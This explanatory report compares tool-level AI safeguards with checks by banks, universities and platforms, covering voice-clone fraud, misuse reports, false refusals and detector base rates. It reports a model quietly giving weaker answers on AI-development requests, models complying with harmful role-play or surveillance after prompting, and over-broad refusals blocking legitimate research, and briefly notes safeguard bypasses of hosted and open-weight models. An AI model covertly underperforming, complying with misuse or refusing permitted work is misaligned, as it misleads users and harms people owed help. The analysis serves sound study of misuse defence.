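# Stopping AI-enabled misuse at the tool or at the institution that receives the output

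## What are the points at which misuse of AI can be stopped?

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Fraudsters phone people using a synthetic copy of a relative's voice, and others generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent research papers and sell authorship of them, can fill their papers with generated text, and some university students hand in such text as their own. Controls against misuse fall into two broad groups. A tool-level safeguard is a restriction or check that the builder or host of the AI system applies, such as a refusal, a demand for proof of consent or an account ban. An institution-level check is a control run by the body that receives the output or acts on it, such as a journal, bank, school or social media platform.

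The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes harms of this kind as well documented but their frequency as poorly known. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and people who have lost money to an impostor are often too embarrassed to report it. Nobody has a firm count of these harms, so any claim about how much a safeguard prevents has a weak basis.

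### Misuse and accident

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetent use. An author who lets a chatbot compile a bibliography and fails to notice that two of the references do not exist has been careless, while a paper mill that pads a fabricated study with fabricated references has misused the tool. In both cases the journal editor receives a manuscript with false references and has to infer the intention.

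"Harmful" is also hard to define. Anderljung and Hazell concede that what counts as harm depends on values, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. Voice fraud and sexual images made without consent are such cases. It is less clear whether a student's use of a chatbot is harmful, since that depends on what the course allows.

### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three steps, which they call the misuse chain: someone acquires the capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and others respond to the harm.

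The capabilities needed for misuse include more than AI. A person who uses a model to design a toxin still needs the ingredients to make it, and a propagandist with a text generator still needs social media accounts that look authentic. Controls on capabilities can therefore target the model or these other resources. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL-E 2. It can also filter requests and outputs, check who its customers are, and withdraw access from those who break its terms. A social media platform can make false accounts harder to obtain by asking for identification.

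Once misuse has happened, the aim is to limit the damage. Platforms can match uploads against known prohibited images, reduce the spread of a post, or label it as AI-generated. Defenders can use the same technology as attackers, since a language model that writes fraudulent emails can also help screen them out.

The last point is response, which covers punishment, compensation and changes to the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them where they came from. Partly as a result, the US government's portal for public comments now includes tests meant to keep out automated submissions.

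A control applied at one step can also be useful mainly at another. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. It helps a platform decide what to do with an image, but does not stop anyone from making one.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the chain, because more facts are known by then and a model's developer often lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. They make exceptions, mainly when the potential harm is very large or later measures do not work well enough.

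### Changing the capability or adapting to it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer division, a causal chain with five steps. A company or researcher develops an AI system (development), the system becomes available to users (diffusion), somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm (use), a first harmful event follows (initial harm), and that event has further consequences (impact). In a case of misuse, the initial harm occurs when the misuser's plan first succeeds.

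Interventions on the development and diffusion of AI change what systems exist, who can use them and on what terms. All later interventions are adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues use to mean reducing the damage while taking the available AI as given. They compare the two approaches to climate policy, which involves both cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

They distinguish three kinds of adaptation, which they illustrate with spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient:

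- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. A company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- Defence accepts that the attack will come and tries to make it fail. The company can train staff to recognise such emails, and can require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- Remedy accepts that the attack has succeeded and limits what follows. The company might keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

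A court sentences an offender after the offence, but Bernardi and colleagues count the threat of a sentence as avoidance because it deters people who have not yet acted.

Bernardi and colleagues base their case for adaptation partly on cost. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can afford to build capable systems, supervising all of them becomes impractical and, in their view, undesirable. Some developers will also release models without safeguards, and restricting a model interferes with its good uses. Opinion has moved toward adaptation. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made the resilience of society a separate area of research, reasoning that the growing number of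 incidents shows prevention alone is insufficient.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most such measures work against AI-related harm. Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues themselves point out that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking.

The two schemes sometimes classify the same control differently. If a bank refuses to open an account for someone who launders the proceeds of fraud, Anderljung and Hazell would count this as removing a non-AI capability at the start of the chain, while Bernardi and colleagues would count it as avoidance, a form of adaptation. The difference between tool-level and institution-level control is simpler because it depends only on who acts.

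### One telephone call, step by step

In an invented case, a fraudster copies half a minute of Daniel's speech from a holiday video he posted online and uploads it to a voice-cloning service, which generates new speech in his voice. Daniel's aunt Ruth then gets a voice message from an unfamiliar account on a messaging app. In Daniel's voice, it says that he has lost his phone and will call shortly. During the call, the same voice asks for $4,000 for a lawyer after a car accident, and Ruth sends the money through her bank's app. This is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the fraudster deceives the victim into making the payment.

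Only the voice company can act at the development step. It decides whether its model will clone anyone's voice from a short clip and whether the output will carry a watermark. At the diffusion step, it decides who can use the service, and it can ask customers to identify themselves or prove that the speaker has agreed to be cloned.

The use begins with the upload, which the company can still refuse. After that, the fraudster needs other people's services. The messaging platform can act against a new account that writes to strangers, and the phone network can block calls that show a false number. Authorities have already fined a network for failing to do so. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports that in January 2024 an estimated tens of thousands of voters received a recorded call in which an imitation of President Biden's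 voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The political consultant behind the call had paid $150 for the audio, which his supplier made with the commercial service ElevenLabs. Authorities fined the consultant $6 million and Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, $1 million.

The initial harm comes when the money leaves Ruth's account, though one could also place it a few minutes earlier, when she believes the voice. Bernardi and colleagues accept that the same events can fit their chain in several ways. Ruth can protect herself by hanging up and ringing Daniel on the number she already has. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a marketing professor's advice that families agree on a safe word. The bank can warn Ruth, ask what the payment is for, or hold it for some hours, but it never hears the voice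 and has to judge by the amount, the payee and her past habits.

The impact is the money Ruth finally loses, and recovering it depends on speed. The FBI tells victims to ask their bank for a recall as soon as they recognise the fraud, and then to file a detailed complaint. It reports 3,574 domestic incidents in 2025 with losses of $833 million, of which $507 million, about 61 per cent, was frozen. The average loss was about $233,000, so these cases look more like payments between businesses than an aunt's transfer to her nephew, and Ruth should not count on the same odds. The police can also trace the receiving account and look for the person who controls it.

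Foran (2026), in *It sounded like my brother*, reported on an Ontario woman who lost more than $12,000 after a call from someone she took for her brother. The trade publication SecureWorld, citing FBI figures, put reported American losses to such "distress scams" at more than $5 million in 2025. That is under one per cent of the $893 million it gives for all AI-enabled fraud, although many families are probably too embarrassed to report their losses.

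### Errors, open models and displacement

Every check makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive treats a legitimate person, payment, paper or image as misuse, as when Daniel really has crashed the car and the bank holds his aunt's payment. A false negative lets misuse through. When an AI system declines a legitimate request, the mistake is usually called a false refusal. For example, Anderljung and Hazell noted that in 2023 DALL-E 2 would not draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

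Barrington and colleagues measured both errors in human listeners. They cloned the voices of 220 people and asked 300 participants to judge whether each clip was real or generated. The participants were right about 67.4 per cent of the real voices and 60.8 per cent of the clones, so they rejected about a third of the genuine speakers and accepted about two in five of the fakes. In a separate experiment, listeners who did not know that any of the voices were artificial took a clone and its original for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. These were mostly short clips of strangers. Ruth knows Daniel's voice well, but she is also frightened and has no reason to suspect a clone, so she could do better or worse. How many flagged cases turn out to be innocent also depends on how rare misuse is among all the cases checked.

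Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model without the developer's supervision. Researchers and small companies can study and adapt such models, but the safeguards are easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the copies. With early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Hosting sites can take a harmful model down, but according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, this hinders many casual misusers more than determined ones. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed models, depending on the capability.

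Displacement happens when misusers who are blocked from one tool, institution or method move to another. If an AI voice company turns a fraudster away, he may find a competitor that asks no questions or run an open-weight model at home. Similarly, if he cannot get a transfer past one bank, he can look for victims at another. The number of requests a company refuses, or payments a bank stops, is therefore an upper limit on the harm it has prevented, which may be much lower.

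Some companies both build AI tools and run platforms that receive their output. Meta builds generative models and runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google builds Gemini and runs YouTube. Such a company can refuse to generate an image, which is a tool-level safeguard, or remove it from its platform, which is an institution-level check.

### What to compare

Choosing between these points requires knowing what information is available at each, how many cases pass through it, and how serious the mistakes made there are. The points differ a good deal in Ruth's case.

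| Who can act | What they have to go on | Which cases they cover | Who bears a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice company | The recording, the script, the customer's account | Clones made with its own service | A customer with a lawful purpose, who loses the tool |
| Messaging platform | The account's age and behaviour, complaints from users | Messages on its own service | An honest user, who loses an account |
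| Phone network | The number and the pattern of calls | Calls on its own lines, whatever produced the voice | A genuine caller, who cannot get through |
| Bank | The amount, the payee, the customer's habits | All its customers' transfers, with or without AI | A customer whose urgent payment arrives late |
| Police | The complaint and the records of the other four | Cases that victims report | An innocent account holder under investigation |

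False negatives also cause losses, and the law largely decides who bears them. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets a cardholder challenge unauthorised charges above $50. The card company stands to lose the rest, so it has a reason to spend money on security. Ruth ordered her transfer herself, so a rule about unauthorised charges does not help her. Unless another rule covers her or her bank chooses to reimburse her, she bears the $4,000 loss, and the company whose service made the voice bears none.

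## What can safeguards built into the tool stop, and what can they not see?

A company that hosts an AI system can act while it trains the model, while the model answers a request, or weeks later, when its staff review an account's activity. It has more information at each later stage. Before training it has only documents, while an investigator about to close an account may have thousands of its messages. The safeguards below are those of general-purpose systems such as chatbots, because consent checks in voice-cloning services, limits on image generators and watermarks raise questions of their own.

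### The safeguards and the information they use

The earliest safeguard is to filter the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes software that finds documents on subjects like weapons development so that the developer can leave them out. The software uses keywords or a classifier, a smaller model trained to sort text into categories. The filter uses no information about users, so it restricts all of them equally. It can also remove useful knowledge, because a model needs much the same biology to help with a vaccine as to help someone modify a pathogen. The model may also combine harmless documents into a harmful capability that the filter was not designed to prevent.

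Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which teaches it to decline some requests. These refusals depend on the words of the conversation. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview for policymakers, cites an 82 per cent reduction in rule-breaking responses from OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place.

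Classifiers can also check requests and answers while the system is in use. Anthropic runs them on every request to its Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 models, and they cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a weaker model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

An identity check lets the host learn something about the person as well as the request, and limit some capabilities to people it has vetted. Ordinary accounts reveal much less. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. According to Fortune (2026), the company restored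 global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later.

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given period. It only counts requests, without checking their content, so it slows down bulk misuse such as spam but doesn't stop a single dangerous question.

Account monitoring draws on the most information. In the simple form Clifford describes, a user whose requests the filters keep blocking may get a warning, temporarily reduced access, or a ban. Large developers also employ investigators. Anthropic's investigators get leads from detection software, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. They then work out what the user was doing, try to identify who is behind it, and close the accounts.

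### The missing-context argument

Most of these safeguards work only if a person or a program can tell misuse from legitimate use. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually cannot. They point out that whether a request is harmful tends to depend on circumstances outside it, and that the misuser decides which of those circumstances the model receives.

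Their main example is phishing. A fraudster asks a chatbot for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that she should click on a link. Honest managers send such emails too. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the fraudster has no reason to show the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, including legitimate marketing. Student cheating raises the same problem, because a model has no way to detect whether a question is part of someone's homework. So does propaganda when the propagandist starts with accurate news summaries and adds a misleading frame afterwards.

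The phishing email breaks no rule, which makes it a different problem from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Developers may be able to fix a jailbreak, but here no safeguard has failed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the attacker uses the output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which defenders have been improving for a couple of decades.

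Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, and reproducing copyrighted text that a model has memorised is also a problem in itself. Their essay originally put intimate images made without consent in the same group, but they corrected this after a reader objected. The model has no information about whether the person pictured consented, so it can refuse such images only by refusing all intimate images. Many developers do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it worthwhile, though they would not say the same of refusing to write any emails.

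Suppose that a share p of the requests in some category are misuse and the model cannot tell which. Refusing the whole category prevents harm H for each misuse request and denies a benefit B for each legitimate one, so it is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B. With invented numbers, if one email request in 10,000 serves a fraud and a legitimate email is worth ten cents to its writer, refusal would have to prevent about $1,000 of harm per fraudulent email. Refusal prevents less harm than the email does, because the fraudster can write it himself or use another model. For intimate images of real people, p is probably much higher. For biological weapons, H may be so large that a developer blocks a whole field of questions to stop a very few people.

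*AI as Normal Technology*, which the pair published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, grants that trained refusals create friction for casual misusers. It also argues against giving the model more context to judge a user's purpose. The model would need extensive access to the user's personal information, which would create new opportunities for data theft and breach the security principle that a system should have only the access its task requires.

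O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objected that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it, so blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is modest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had listed exceptions themselves. Information available to a model's host but not to the model is a harder test of their argument.

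### What an account's history shows

The missing-context argument concerns a model judging a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say in a footnote that judging an account is easier. An account may have made hundreds of queries, and an investigator can also compare them with an attack that has since taken place.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a China-based studio with more than 20 fake dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users, while it advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange showed the payments or the deception. Anthropic's investigators uncovered the scheme by looking across the operator's accounts, and banned it.

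In a small number of the sampled conversations, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway. In some of these, the user had just disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The model had enough context in these cases, so the failure was in its refusal training.

Misusers often reveal the context of their requests themselves, because they also use the model for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose workers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. They also had it write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the target amount for the final extraction. In isolated cases, a user asking for tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation. Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager whose requests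 for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists each looked mundane. But in briefings that Claude helped write for a superior, the manager presented the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls.

More careful people leave less evidence of their intent in their conversations. Anthropic treats open malicious intent as a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated, and adds that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers assumed they were doing basic or defensive science. Checking such researchers' conversation histories for malicious intent would find nothing, because they have none.

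In two of Anthropic's cases, scientists used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or to incapacitating agents. The biology classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because its purpose is to keep novices from obtaining known weapons. Anthropic concluded that where it cannot reliably identify a user's intent, a classifier cannot both enable the benefit and prevent the harm. In this field, a leading developer has therefore come close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

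### What the misuse reports leave out

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic's August 2025 update) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals include bans for misuse, for breaches of the ordinary terms of service, and for use from countries that the company does not serve. For a study of attackers' methods, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts that it had enough detail about, so they may not be typical.

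In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals and 1,700 succeeded, which is about 3 per cent of the appeals and one in 850 bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because people the company wrongly bans may never appeal, and the company itself decides the appeals.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much misuse they miss. Their reports give the number of misusers detected, but not what share of all misusers that is. A thousand closed accounts could mean that a company caught 90 per cent of about 1,100 misusers, or 1 per cent of 100,000. Anthropic's bans doubled during 2025, which could reflect more misuse, more customers or better detection.

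A developer could learn more about what its safeguards miss by having investigators examine a random sample of accounts that no system had flagged. Anthropic did a related search when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. The search covered a group the company already suspected, so it provides little evidence about other users.

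The published cases are also ones Anthropic chose for its September report as "the most notable and novel threat activity." To its credit, it included failures. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied across many sessions without any intervention.

Closing an account may not stop the harm either. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in countries the company does not serve access to its models, and the operator regained access within days. OpenAI banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model had refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already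 noted that people misusing AI were increasingly combining several models, so that no single developer sees the whole operation.

The damage is as hard to measure as the number of misusers. OpenAI's main evidence on the Cambodian romance scam is what the scammers typed. It suggests that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but the company could not verify this. The reports show that monitoring finds real operations, some of them large, but not how much fraud or espionage would have taken place without it.

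### False refusals and what classifiers cost

A developer can catch more misuse by refusing more requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release and launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

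In August 2026 Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. It mostly helps people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, though clinicians also get more help. Because the figure is a relative reduction, it does not give the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate biology requests that the classifier still stops. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to a weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

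Anthropic had, by contrast, made its cybersecurity classifier stricter. The export controls of June followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Yet every model Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration produced the same result, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, since its product was off the market at the time. If the finding is right, the new classifier causes more false refusals for programmers while withholding very little from attackers.

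Classifiers also take computing power. They check every request, so the computing bill grows with total use, however rare misuse is, and the developer pays it first. Safeguards take staff time too. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

Security staff and researchers lose most from false refusals, because their legitimate work looks most like misuse. A hospital's security staff, for example, need to find the same network vulnerabilities as an attacker. AI researchers have had a similar experience. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours of Fable 5's release, after readers noticed a paragraph in its 319-page safety document disclosing that the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. A user could therefore mistake a deliberately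 poor answer for the model's best, whereas after an open refusal the user at least knows to look elsewhere. Anthropic now says on a support page that when the checks on its Fable models hand a request to a weaker model, the switch is meant to be visible.

The restrictions also hinder those who check the developer's claims. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also held back confidential test questions because Anthropic requires users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Keeping this data helps investigators find misuse but reduces honest users' privacy.

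### Verified access

Developers have responded by giving vetted users less restricted models. OpenAI does this for security professionals through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the programme was growing in April from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for defensive work with fewer restrictions. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.

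Verification supplies some of the context that a request lacks. The tool in effect relies on institutions for it, since an employer or a laboratory already knows who works there and under what rules. This leaves out people who have no suitable institution. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but the program is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, which would exclude a biologist working independently.

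Verifying a user's identity does not establish their purpose either. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and the company did not assert that they intended harm. It still concluded that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It also thinks these programmes need information about accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to detect misuse afterwards.

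### Open weights and falling costs

Most of these safeguards work only on hosted models, and people can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. They then have no account that a provider could monitor or close, and they can reverse even the refusals trained into the model. Clifford cites a study in which doing this to Llama, Meta's family of open models, cost less than $200. Filtering the training data is the safeguard most likely to survive a download, because the model never acquires the dangerous capability, though the Frontier Model Forum does not consider it sufficient by itself. The technology blog Educated Guesswork calls guardrails "modestly effective" for hosted models and argues that open models are already powerful enough for many people who want to misuse them.

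Control over closed models also weakens over time, because training a model to a given capability gets cheaper, as Bernardi and colleagues describe. At the pace of their GPT-3 example, a capability that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years.

Capabilities also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to an unauthorised distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. In Anthropic's research, distillation could help a model progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects.

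In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions on release gain a few months at most, governments should use that time to strengthen the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and others that are poorly protected. A society that relied on restriction alone would be exposed as soon as someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

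How much a delay of a few months helps depends on the harm. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and defenders with such a head start can find and repair software flaws before attackers have the same capability. Phishing emails and cloned voices do not exploit flaws that a programmer can repair, so a delay helps against these frauds only if employers, banks and families use it to change their procedures.

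## Why do accurate detectors accuse innocent people?

A detector can correctly clear 99 of every 100 honest cases and still flag mostly honest ones. Honest essays and payments usually far outnumber dishonest ones, and 1 per cent of a very large group can outnumber 90 per cent of a small one.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose an institution checks N cases. The base rate b is the share of them that are misuse, so there are b·N cases of misuse and (1 − b)·N legitimate cases. The detection rate s is the share of misuse that the check flags, and the false positive rate f is the share of legitimate cases that it flags by mistake. The check therefore rightly flags s·b·N cases and wrongly flags f·(1 − b)·N. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse, and N cancels out:

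precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

In an illustrative case, a university checks 10,000 essays, 5 per cent of them dishonest, with a detector that flags 90 per cent of dishonest essays and 1 per cent of honest ones. It flags 450 of the 500 dishonest essays and 95 of the 9,500 honest ones. Precision, the share of flagged essays that are dishonest, is 450/545, or 83 per cent, so about one in six flagged students is innocent.

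A bank uses a check with the same two rates on 1,000,000 payments, of which 1 in 5,000 is fraudulent. It flags 180 of the 200 frauds and 9,998 of the 999,800 honest payments. Precision falls to 1.8 per cent, and the bank flags about 56 honest customers for every fraud it catches. The check's maker could still truthfully advertise that it classifies 99 per cent of payments correctly.

When misuse is this rare, reducing false positives raises precision far more than catching extra fraud does. If the bank's check caught every fraud, precision would rise only to 2 per cent. Cutting its false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise precision to 15 per cent.

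Institutions seldom know their base rate, but they know what share of cases they flag. If a check flags a share q of all cases, at most f/q of its flags are wrong. The university above flags 5.45 per cent of its essays, so at most 18 per cent of its flags are wrong. This limit holds only if f is right for the institution's own cases.

### When a flag justifies action

Whether to act on a flag depends on what the action would do. The comparison is the one a developer makes before refusing a whole category of requests. Acting is worthwhile when p·H exceeds (1 − p)·C, where p is now the probability that the flagged case is misuse, H the harm prevented and C the cost of wrongly stopping a legitimate case. Solving for p gives a threshold:

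act when p > C / (H + C)

Without other evidence about the case, p is simply the precision of the check.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a university considers it ten times as bad to fail an innocent student as to let a cheat pass. With H at 1 and C at 10, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent, so a flag with a precision of 83 per cent does not justify a fail. The university could instead ask the student to explain the essay in a meeting. If the meeting takes up an awkward half hour of an innocent student's time, so that C is 0.1, and exposes half of the cheats, so that H is 0.5, the threshold is only 17 per cent.

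Only 1.8 per cent of the bank's flags are right, but some steps are still worthwhile. If a short delay and a phone call cost an honest customer $5 in time and annoyance, and save a defrauded one $4,000, they are worthwhile when more than about 0.1 per cent of flags are right. Closing the account might cost an honest customer $500, which raises that threshold to 11 per cent.

Delays and questions do little harm, largely because the institution can undo them. A bank can release a payment an hour later, while a student may carry a misconduct finding for years. Delays and questions also give the institution information, so after a phone call the bank has a much better idea of whether the payment is fraudulent.

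The rule adds together harms to different people. A false accusation harms one student, while the harm of undetected cheating is spread over a class and everyone who relies on the degree. Someone who thinks punishing the innocent is wrong in itself will want a higher threshold than an estimate of C would give.

A second check can raise p a great deal. If the bank runs another check with the same rates on its 10,178 flagged payments, 162 frauds and about 100 honest payments remain flagged, and precision rises from 1.8 to 62 per cent. However, 38 frauds now get through, up from 20. The calculation assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both react to the same harmless feature, such as a customer's first payment abroad, honest customers who fail one will tend to fail the other, and the second check adds little.

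### What AI-text detectors measure

Schools and universities ran into these problems with AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Plagiarism software looks for a matching source. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building such software, recalls in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a matched sentence and a publication date held up in a hearing. Generated text has no source to match. An AI detector typically returns a verdict and a score, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that it cannot cite evidence anyone could check.

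Some detectors measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text's words are according to a language model, and burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across the text. Language models tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. But people who write in plain, common phrases also produce low-perplexity text. Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and generated writing. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers.

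Both methods measure style. Unlike a watermark, style is only circumstantial evidence of who wrote the words, and it is not evidence of whose ideas they express.

A detector flags a text when its score passes a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more misses. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions choose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, and set the threshold to meet it. Precision, the share of flagged essays that are misuse, also depends on how common misuse is, so a flag is less reliable in a more honest class. With a cap of 0.5 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, precision is 90 per cent if 5 per cent of essays are misuse, but about 65 per cent if only 1 per cent are.

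### The early detectors

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. It caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text, according to *Reimagining pharmacology education*. If 5 per cent of students had submitted AI-written work, about 87 per cent of those the detector flagged would have been innocent.

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and taken from a Chinese educational forum. On average the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one. The same detectors classified 88 essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly. The TOEFL essays that all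 seven flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggests that the detectors penalised a limited range of expression.

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI-detection software to universities, replied that its own false positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Goldbach still cited the 61 per cent figure in November 2026 as evidence against detectors in general, although it comes from a test of seven 2023 products on 91 essays.

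### Universities that switched detectors off

Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It estimated that the detector could have mislabelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted to Turnitin the previous year (Token Runner, *Detectors Out*, 2026). The University of Waterloo did the same in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English (*Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*). Indiana University's Kelley School of Business tells its staff that no detector is approved because the tools are "highly unreliable" (Tom's Guide, *A major university just banned AI detectors*).

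*Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a February memo from Washington State University, reports that the university ran 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. It estimates that even a false positive rate of 1 per cent would have led to about 1,485 wrong flags. At that rate, the estimate is slightly too high, because it counts every assessment, including those that students did write with AI. The memo also omits the total number of flags, so readers cannot calculate what share of them was wrong.

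According to the university's records, a third of the cases of alleged AI use that came before its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. The boards found only that the accusations lacked support, so some of these students may have used AI. But each went through a hearing even though the university already prohibited cases that rested on a detector alone. The detector's report also went only to the instructor, so students had no warning and no chance to explain before the instructor became suspicious. Complaints to the university showed growing distress and anger.

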